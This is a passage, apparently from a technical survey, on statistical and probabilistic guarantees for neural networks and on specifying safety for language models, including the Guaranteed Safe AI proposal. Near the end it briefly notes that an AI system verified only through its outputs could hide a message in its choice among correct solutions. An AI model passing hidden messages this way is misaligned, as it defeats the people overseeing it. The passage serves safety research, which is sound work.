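| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 seconds |

The fresh samples matter. Without them, the error on this task was 3.4%, because many boxes had looked safe only for lack of data.

### Why volume is not probability

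All these percentages are shares of volume, which can be far from the probability of a failure in operation. The two-input network shows how far apart the two can be:

| Where the inputs fall | Probability that y exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole square | 4% |
| Evenly over the part where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5 | 0% |
| Evenly over the corner where x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 at most 0.1 | 100% |

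Volume also depends on how the designers encode the inputs. Suppose a collision-avoidance network gives wrong advice whenever the intruder is closer than 6,076 feet. Those distances cover 10% of the ACAS Xu distance scale. If the designers had instead used the logarithm of the distance, with the scale starting at 61 feet, the same fault would cover two-thirds of the scale.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) explains that counting violations is the special case in which the inputs are uniformly distributed. The paper's program also accepts other distributions. It splits the region much as exact counting does, but weights each piece by its probability. For the two-input network, the 20 small squares put the violation rate between 2.3% and 7.8%. When the inputs come from the corner in the table, the same squares put the probability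 of a violation between 86% and 100%.

Such bounds are certain if the distribution is right. They also make it possible to verify some properties of whole populations, for example that a bank approves disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate similar bounds for inputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their program uses samples to place the cuts close to the edge of the failing region. On ACAS Xu property 2, they put the probability of a safe output at 98.5% or more for N1,6 and at 97.2% or less for N3,1. These ranges don't overlap, so for this distribution the first network is better. (The paper says an output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The original property forbids the highest,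 so anyone using these figures should check which version the program tested.)

To determine how often the aircraft gets bad advice under property 2, a team would need to know how often the property's extreme combination of speeds occurs, as well as the distribution over the covered inputs.

### Equal rates, different dangers

Even with a realistic distribution, a violation rate counts every violation equally. Suppose two collision-avoidance networks each differ from the lookup table on 4% of inputs. One advises needless weak turns when the intruder is ten miles away. The other advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and straight ahead. Their violation rates are the same, but only the second network is likely to cause a collision.

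Reporting the violation rate at each limit in a hierarchy captures some of this difference. For the two-input network, y exceeds 0.8 on 4% of the square, 0.9 on 1%, and 1 nowhere. A second network might also exceed 0.8 on 4% of the square but reach 50 there, and the rates at higher limits would distinguish it from the first.

Where the failures occur also matters, because a controller acts repeatedly. A failing region that the system passes through in one step may do little harm, but one where it tends to stay can produce the same wrong action many times. Neither the violation rate nor the hierarchy captures this difference, so the team has to simulate the whole system or analyse it as the VerSAILLE work did for the cruise controller.

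### What the measurements are good for

Ranking networks by violation rate makes sense when the rates are measured for the same property, region and input distribution, and their intervals don't overlap. The team should also compare how severe the violations are, since the network with fewer violations may have worse ones.

**Locating faults** is a better use of these tools, because a list of failing boxes is informative even if nobody knows how likely inputs are to fall in them. An expert can read a box's limits in feet and degrees and choose new training examples inside it. A person can review 136 boxes by hand, but not 4,929.

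*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a list of unsafe regions to build a **runtime guard** for a navigating robot. The paper notes that treating part of a safe area as unsafe is acceptable, but that treating an unsafe area as safe would compromise safety. A cautious guard therefore acts in every box not listed as safe, including undecided ones.

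For the two-input network, with squares of side 1/16, such a guard would intervene on 7.8% of the input square, although only 4% needs it. Smaller squares would reduce unnecessary interventions. If the safe list comes from ε-ProVe, up to 0.5% of each box may break the property without triggering the guard, so a guard against a serious hazard should use boxes that a sound method has proved safe.

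## Statistical guarantees from sampling

A team without a proof can still run the network on randomly drawn inputs and use the results to bound its probability of failure. Such a bound is the third kind of "mostly safe".

### The parts of a statistical guarantee

Take the two-input network whose output y is the distance between its inputs. After 300 random tests in which y never exceeds 0.99, a tester can state: "With 95% confidence, y exceeds 0.99 on at most 1% of inputs drawn evenly from the square." This guarantee has three parts:

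- The **failure probability**, 1%, limits how often the network breaks the property.
- The **confidence**, 95%, limits how often the test misleads. If the true failure probability were above 1%, a run this clean would happen at most 5% of the time.
- The **input distribution**, "drawn evenly from the square", determines which inputs the 1% refers to.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write such guarantees as P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where ε is the bound on the failure probability and 1 − δ is the confidence. Their input distribution is the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in actual use.

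The 95% confidence level is not the probability that the network meets the limit. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate, made before the test, of how good the network is likely to be.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a network fails on each random input with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, find the p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

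(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So 300 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure probability, and 3,000 support 0.1%. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9, so the same limit requires about 2.3 times as many tests. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

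The property y ≤ 0.8 fails on 4% of the square. The chance that 75 random tests all miss the fault is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. This agrees with the rule of three, which gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/75, or 4%, when 75 tests find no failures.

The 3/n rule applies to one round of testing on one network. Suppose a team retrains its network ten times, and every version still fails on 4% of inputs. The chance that at least one version passes all 75 tests is 38%, so choosing a version that passed does not give 95% confidence. The team would need about 130 tests per version to keep 95% confidence across ten attempts. If one of a fixed number n of tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

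### Very low failure rates

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, a figure often quoted for civil airliners, a system has to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years. Testing would still take too long if faults were fixed along the way. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the bug-fixing records of six programs and estimated that finding the last bug before reaching the target reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

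Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion another way. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a system run for t hours without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failure. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

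The safety target for cars is less extreme, but still hard to demonstrate by driving. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence that autonomous vehicles are safe. Showing with 95% confidence that they match the human rate would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news report on the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

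Neural networks can run much faster than real time. If a controller makes one decision per second, 3 billion hours contain about 11 trillion decisions. A computer that runs a small network a million times per second can compute them all in four months and check each output against a written postcondition. But consecutive decisions are not independent, and the inputs have to come from a simulator. If the simulator never shows a low sun, even a very long test will not reveal a failure caused by one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but warned that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs can be trusted.

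In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher argues that such calculations are useful even when their assumptions are unrealistic. If, even under ideal conditions, a claim would need more evidence than a team has, it is certainly too optimistic.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers do not usually start a test with no information about their system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine test results with earlier evidence. The assessor makes one statement before the test, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε." Many different sets of beliefs are consistent with this statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. For a test without failures, that is a failure rate of either exactly ε or just above the required limit p. After n clean tests, the confidence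 c that the rate is within the limit is:

c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the confidence before the test. The table applies the formula to cars, with the human death rate as p and a rate 100 times lower as ε:

| Confidence before driving that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
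| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough, so the driving adds nothing. The result is therefore only as good as the reason for the starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved safe. They also list formal verification of neural networks as a possible source of evidence.

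Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method's past successes could justify a strong belief that it will succeed again. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92%, and few methods have even that much quantitative evidence.

The number of tests needed also depends on how much the assessor assumes beforehand. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many tasks a program must complete to establish a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly. An assessor who initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 tasks without failure. One who commits to only a few of the probabilities implied by that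 assumption, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861. A single failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320. Such cautious methods still cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates without relying mainly on strong beliefs held before the test.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is a weaker form of local robustness. It requires only that the network rarely assign a different label to an input chosen at random within distance ε of the reference image.

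The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the network. If the label stays the same in all 6,905 runs for an image, a tester can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of the region changes it, whether the network has 13,000 parameters or 138 million. Sampling all 77 vision-transformer problems that the best verifier left unsolved in 2026 would take about 532,000 runs, a small job for a graphics processor. Most of the problems would probably pass, because the set excludes images with easily found counterexamples, but a pass would not rule out counterexamples that are harder to find.

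A simple classifier can be almost perfectly robust to random noise without being locally robust. One example has 3,072 inputs, as many as a small colour photograph, and each can move up or down by the same maximum amount. The label changes if the movements add up to more than a tenth of their largest possible total. Random movements mostly cancel out, so they change the label with a probability below 1 in 10²¹. An attacker can change it just by raising every input by slightly more than a tenth of the permitted amount.

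### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to get a guarantee that also holds against an attacker. It builds a new classifier around an existing network, called the base network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the base network on each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

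This voting procedure is the smoothed classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that its answer cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is the probability that the base network gives the top label to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a tester can replace p_B with 1 − p_A, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. The formula then becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

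To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, all copies with a different label lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.58. More than half the copies keep their label until the centre reaches the boundary. The 2019 paper also proves that no larger radius follows from these probabilities alone.

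The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.58 allows one value to change by 148 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in a small photograph to change by 2.7 levels each, so it covers the two-level changes that some of the competition's image classifiers had to withstand. If all the values in a 150,528-value image change, the same radius allows less than half a level each. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) addresses the smaller change allowed per value in larger images.

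The tester has to estimate p_A from samples. The table shows the largest radius that a test can support with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, when every noisy copy gets the same label:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 1.21 |

The method treats the base network as a black box, so it works for networks far too large for a full proof. It needs many runs, and each hundredfold increase in their number adds only about 0.3 to the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the method gives no radius if the lower limit for p_A is below 0.5.

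The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The base network may mislabel the original image even if it labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly, so a team that certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the base network has no guarantee. The deployed system has to run the network many times for each image and take a majority vote, which may be too slow for a car or an aircraft. A vote with few copies can also differ from the true majority, so the system should decline to answer when the result is close.

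### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. Suppose a simple formula approximates a network's output, and a tester measures the formula's error on 99 random inputs. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 1% chance of being the largest, so with probability 99% it will not exceed the largest of the first 99 errors. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

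That 99% is an average over all possible sets of 99 inputs, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. A stricter guarantee adds a confidence level to cover this risk but needs more samples.

The probabilistic mode of NNV3, the verification tool from Tumlin and colleagues, turns this idea into a verdict on a property:

1. Search at random for a counterexample.
2. Train a simpler model to imitate the network.
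3. Measure the simpler model's error on a fresh set of random inputs, and use conformal prediction to set a limit on it.
4. Calculate the simpler model's possible outputs and widen this set by the limit.
5. Report "unsatisfiable" if the widened set contains no output that breaks the property.

With 99.9% confidence, the output for a random input falls inside the set with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee took 9,230 samples per property, the fewest needed for both percentages if the limit is the second-largest sampled error.

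Tumlin and colleagues tested the mode on three properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. It returned "unsatisfiable" for all three, taking between 111 and 132 seconds on each. By contrast, NNV3's exact method reached its 15-minute limit on 17 of 40 problems for the much smaller ACAS Xu networks. Other verifiers solve all of those problems, so this comparison only shows what the mode gains within NNV3.

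"Unsatisfiable" is a weaker result here than after a proof, because up to 0.1% of inputs may produce outputs outside the set, including unsafe ones. For a single property, plain sampling gives an equally strong guarantee after 6,905 tests without a failure, and it doesn't need a simpler model. The conformal method has the advantage of producing a set of outputs, which a team can check against further properties or use in the next stage of an analysis.

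### Inputs that drift

A statistical guarantee can stop being true when the mix of inputs changes, even if the network stays the same. TaxiNet, for example, misjudged the aircraft's heading in 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones. If a tenth of the test images are dark, its error rate is 12.5%. If half the images are dark in winter, the rate rises to 27.4%.

A team can notice this by comparing the share of dark images in operation with the share in the test, but only if it thought to check lighting. The conformal method provides a more general check. With 99.9% coverage, about 10 out of 10,000 new inputs should have errors above the limit, and 30 would be a clear warning. The inputs need no labels, because the check only compares the network with the simpler model.

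Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that groups recorded inputs into boxes by features the network has learned. It accepts new inputs that fall in boxes where the network did well and rejects those in boxes where the network did badly. A growing share of inputs outside every box is a sign of drift. The researchers have not yet derived a guarantee that covers the monitor and network together. A monitor can also be safe but useless, for example if it rejects every input.

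### An attacker who chooses the inputs

An attacker does not draw inputs from the test distribution. If a network fails on 0.1% of inputs, even an attacker who guesses at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 3,000 attempts, by the 3/n rule. Attackers who can calculate which changes affect the output most need far fewer attempts.

Random tests cannot reveal this weakness, so the team has to search for counterexamples deliberately. If the search finds one where thousands of random tests found none, the statistical bound may still be correct, but it offers no protection against an attacker. In operation, the warning signs are failures more frequent than the bound allows and inputs that share an unusual feature. Randomised smoothing protects against chosen inputs, but only within its certified radius.

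### Tests and failures that are not independent

Suppose a car's camera network processes 3,000 frames from ten drives without an error. If the frames were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 0.1%. But if the weather or the road determines whether the network succeeds for a whole drive, the team has only ten independent tests, and the limit is 26%.

A team can look for clusters of failures only if the test produced some. If 30 of 3,000 independent frames fail, the frame right after a failure should also fail about 1% of the time. If it fails 80% of the time, the team should count drives instead of frames as independent samples.

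*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how doubt about whether tests are independent affects an assessor's confidence. In its example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a program fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each success raises confidence. If the assessor has some doubt, confidence rises at first and then falls as the run of successes grows. A very long run can also have other explanations, such as tests that were too easy or a checker that missed failures.

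If the program may be entirely free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior belief that there are no faults and a 10% belief that outcomes tend to repeat, confidence can never exceed 87.5% under the cautious method. Once it levels off, more tests of the same kind do not help. The team needs different evidence, such as a check of the test equipment using deliberately inserted faults.

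A related problem is that backup systems may fail together. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote once per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment they describe, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder for all versions. For example, a snow-covered stop sign may fool several networks at once.

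A team should therefore count joint failures directly. But if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, the team probably won't see a joint failure even in a century of testing.

### Failures too rare to sample

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. In the two-input network, y exceeds 0.99 on 0.01% of the square. A tester needs a million samples to see about 100 such cases, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

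**Importance sampling** draws more inputs from the places where failures are likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the tester samples only from two squares with sides of 0.1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together they make up 2% of the area, and 0.5% of the inputs in them fail. About 20,000 samples now produce 100 failures. Multiplying 0.5% by 2% gives the correct overall failure rate of 0.01%.

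This works only if the tester knows where to look for failures. If the network also failed near the centre, samples from the corners would miss those failures and the estimate would be too low. Drawing some samples from the whole square is a sensible precaution, because a failure outside the chosen areas would show that the sampling plan is incomplete.

**Multi-level splitting** estimates the probability of failure in stages. In the example, 1% of inputs give an output above 0.9, and 1% of those give an output above 0.99. The tester estimates each percentage separately and multiplies them. To get samples for the second stage, the program makes small random changes to inputs that scored above 0.9 and keeps the changed inputs that still do. Bensalem and colleagues cite earlier work that uses this method to estimate the probability that a random change to an image fools a network.

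Splitting can miss rare failures that are far from the inputs that passed the earlier stages. Suppose another network gives outputs above 0.9 in both corners, but outputs above 0.99 only near (0, 1). A program that explores only the corner at (1, 0) in the second stage would find no failures. Repeating the calculation from different starting samples can reveal this, because the estimates will differ. But if every run misses the same region, the estimates will be similar but too low.

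## Specifying safety for language models and general-purpose AI

Every guarantee so far relies on a test of whether an output is acceptable. For a steering controller, the test is an inequality. A language model's output is text, and the criterion may be "do not help anyone cause harm", which is much harder to write as a constraint. Researchers have had more success with narrower criteria, such as whether a sentence is a question about a certain subject or whether an answer contains a forbidden word.

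### Small networks that classify sentences

Lawmakers have proposed requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks, so a chatbot has to recognise the question however the user words it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found that an early open-source chatbot, instructed to watch for such questions, recognised only 58% of them. They therefore trained and verified small networks as filters, one for questions about the chatbot's identity and one for medical questions.

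In each filter, a language model with 22 million parameters turns the sentence into a vector, and a classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons labels the vector. The verifier analyses only the classifier. For the identity filter, the property is that every vector in a given box gets the label "question about identity".

Choosing the box is hard because most points near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence, whereas every point near an image is another image, and no reliable method turns a vector back into text. The researchers therefore measured both how many boxes a verifier could prove and how many unseen variants of the original sentences fell inside a box. Most of the variants had typing errors or small changes such as a missing or repeated word.

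| Boxes | Questions | Boxes proved | Variants inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence | Identity | 89% | 2% |
| Tiny cube around each sentence | Medical | 98% | 0.1% |
| Cube ten times as wide | Identity | 2% | 38% |
| Cube ten times as wide | Medical | 38% | 28% |
| Box around altered versions of each sentence | Identity | 12% | 48% |
| Box around altered versions of each sentence | Medical | 62% | 29% |

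The tiny cubes look best if you count only proofs, but for medical questions they contain just 10 of 11,209 variants, so a user who mistypes one letter would probably get no guarantee. Boxes around altered versions of a question work better because they extend mainly in the directions in which rewording moves the vector. Adversarial training on these boxes raised the proved share to 45% for identity questions and 82% for medical ones. The verifier α,β-CROWN then proved 88% of the medical boxes.

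The last column counts variants in any box, whether or not the box has a proof. If the proved boxes contain a proportionate share of those variants, only about a fifth to a quarter of the variants have a guarantee after this training.

A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. One question in the data was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A chatbot reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two people checked 50 rewordings of identity questions. One judged the label wrong for 20% and the other for 24%, though they agreed poorly on which ones. If a box contains a sentence like this, the proof is still correct, but it guarantees that the classifier mislabels the sentence.

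If a box meant for dangerous requests also contains a harmless sentence, the filter will block that sentence, but if a box meant for safe requests contains a dangerous one, the proof can certify it as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter has to catch. Their training also made the filter more cautious. When the training included rewordings, the filter caught 99% of identity questions, up from 91%, but only 85% of its alarms were correct, down from 96%.

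safeNLP, the set of sentence classifiers that Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 competition, is of this kind. Each of the winner's counterexamples for safeNLP is a vector, and there may be no sentence that produces it, so a developer can't just read it to find out what went wrong.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in that competition, and they usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a million harmless answers and one harmful one, so a specification has to limit the probability of a harmful answer. A typical example from *Lumos* (2025) requires the response to be safe with probability at least 0.99 for prompts drawn from a stated distribution of prompts that tend to elicit harm. A tester can check this by sampling prompts. A model that meets this specification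 can still respond unsafely to as many as 10,000 of every million such prompts.

Sampling gives little information about much rarer failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of each answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The method searches this tree for harmful answers:

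1. Pick the most promising partial answer. Its score combines its probability with how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity for 64 harmful sample answers rather than 64 harmless ones.
2. Extend it with each of the most likely next tokens.
3. If an extension breaks the rule, add its probability to the total and stop extending it.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

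If the model picks a certain first token with probability 0.01 and then a forbidden word with probability 0.02, that branch adds 0.0002 to the total. The branches don't overlap, so the total cannot exceed the true probability. A poor score in the first step makes the search less effective but can't make the bound wrong. The method needs a rule under which a harmful text remains harmful whatever follows it.

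In the tests below, the prompts asked for dangerous information, and the rule forbade three terms. The temperature setting controls how random the model's choices are.

| Model | Temperature | Range from sampling (95% confidence) | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 0 to 3.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 0 to 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 0 to 26.4% | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

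The ranges from sampling are wide because each test had a budget of only 1,000 tokens. A limit of 4.9% corresponds to about 73 answers without a failure. With 100,000 such answers, the limit would fall to about 0.004%.

The proved bound is most useful for showing that a failure exists. If 10 million people send the Llama prompt at a temperature of 0.8, the model will give at least about six forbidden answers on average. Ordinary sampling might need more than a million answers to find one. In one experiment, the search also found an odd token that the model rarely chose but that always led to forbidden answers. Developers can use such answers to retrain the model.

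However, a lower bound can't show that a model is safe. In principle, the same tree could also give a proved upper bound, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the complete harmless answers found. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers of 128 tokens, and a search will usually cover too little of the total probability for the bound to be useful.

The list of forbidden terms is also a poor measure of harm. It misses answers that convey the same information in other words, and it flags some answers that do little damage. In one test, the flagged answers warned that the activity was illegal and then named a widely used networking package. Nazeri and colleagues allow a trained classifier or human moderators to replace the list. With a classifier, the bound applies to the answers the classifier flags, so the proof depends on an unverified network, as it did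 with the stop sign detector.

Before releasing a model, a company needs to know about failures across all the prompts users will send. A failure that occurs once in a billion prompts would escape almost any test, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce it about once a day. According to Nazeri and colleagues, existing methods for forecasting such failures give estimates without proven limits on their error. Some of these methods sample prompts from datasets, and another uses importance sampling, with answers from deliberately unsafe versions of the model.

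### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A more ambitious approach is to specify what an AI system may do to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
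- A **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

In the small example of the car in a cross-wind, the equations of motion were the world model, "stay on the road" was the specification, and the verifier and theorem prover supplied the proof. Without a world model, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, but harm is usually a later effect of those outputs.

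It may be enough to check what an AI system produces, without understanding the system itself. Suppose a language model translates a program from one programming language to another. The specification is that both programs behave identically and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. If a verifier proves this, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the translation.

The paper ranks safety specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety they would provide if they worked:

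| Level | Specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A model trained only to predict text |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Raters choose the better of two answers |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets rules in ordinary language | An AI judge applies a written policy |
| 3 | People write formal rules for a few limited properties | The ACAS Xu properties |
| 4 | A logical rule uses networks to recognise human concepts | "If the detector reports a stop sign, brake" |
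| 5 | AI writes the parts of a formal specification, and people audit all of them | Experts approve rules that a language model drafted |
| 6 | People write formal rules for safety as a whole | A complete definition of harm for one kind of system |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in every context | No example exists |

The other two components have similar scales. World models range from none to a specification that holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read and check. Automated attacks on a model reach level 4 of 10 on the verifier scale, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

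### Why harm is hard to define

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what happens afterwards, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but there is no reliable way to extract beliefs from a large network. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

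A team can use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the list of forbidden terms. But a model trained to avoid those terms may learn to give the same information in other words. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. A capable system may therefore need a much more accurate specification than a weak system does.

Another option is to learn the specification from people's choices. But even unlimited data about those choices usually fit several different sets of preferences, and the learned specification is typically a network that nobody can interpret. The paper also suggests using several specifications at once, or deliberately cautious ones that forbid some harmless actions. For example, a system might have to avoid influencing anything outside its task.

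A precise definition can leave out most of what people mean by safety. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They prove that no safe and trusted system can solve every problem that people can provably solve.

The proof uses a program G that runs the system on G's own code. If the system answers "G always stops", G loops forever. Otherwise, G stops. A safe system therefore can't give that answer. But anyone who assumes the system is safe can deduce that G stops, and so can solve a problem that the system can't.

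This does not mean that every highly capable system is dangerous. Under the paper's definition, a system that always answers "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives a terrorist correct instructions. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real systems could use other, more practical definitions.

### Objections to guaranteed safety, and the replies

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have criticised the idea of formal guarantees for advanced AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a reply by a co-author of the original proposal.

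**Limits of world models.** Dickson mainly objects that a proof can apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of reality. For example, engineers proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the surface safely. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

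A model of the world can be correct without being exact. For example, it might only set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, without predicting its value. If the model allows for everything that can happen, a proof based on it also holds in reality. A runtime monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safer backup when they differ.

This answer is convincing when someone can justify the 50-degree limit. The reply also cites a table-tennis robot that learned in simulation as evidence that a simplified model can be good enough, but the simulation has no certified error limit. For a chatbot, a model that allowed for everything a reader might do with an answer would probably rule out nearly every useful answer.

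**Guarantees may last only a short time.** Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

The defenders respond that a guarantee covering only a short period can be enough if the system has a reliable backup. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still take over safely after the next couple of steps. This suits a power grid or a vehicle with a safe fallback, but it doesn't help once a user has read a dangerous answer.

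**Existing tools can't verify large networks.** Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond them, and that treating its rounded arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. The proposal avoids much of this problem by checking outputs, as with the translated program, rather than the network itself. This only works for outputs with a checkable specification, and even then a system could hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions.

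One remedy is to require a proof that there is only one correct solution. The system can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, the choice between them could convey 10 bits.

An earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would have required DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopelessly beyond current science, and Dickson argues that it would mean simulating whole human bodies. The proposal's defenders suggest checking only whether a virus's proteins could get it into human cells. That check would also block some useful gene therapies and miss other ways DNA might cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a still narrower goal, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens.

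**AI may not help in time.** Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but expects much less help with world models and specifications. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that success rates on a standard set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics, so finding proofs is now less of an obstacle.

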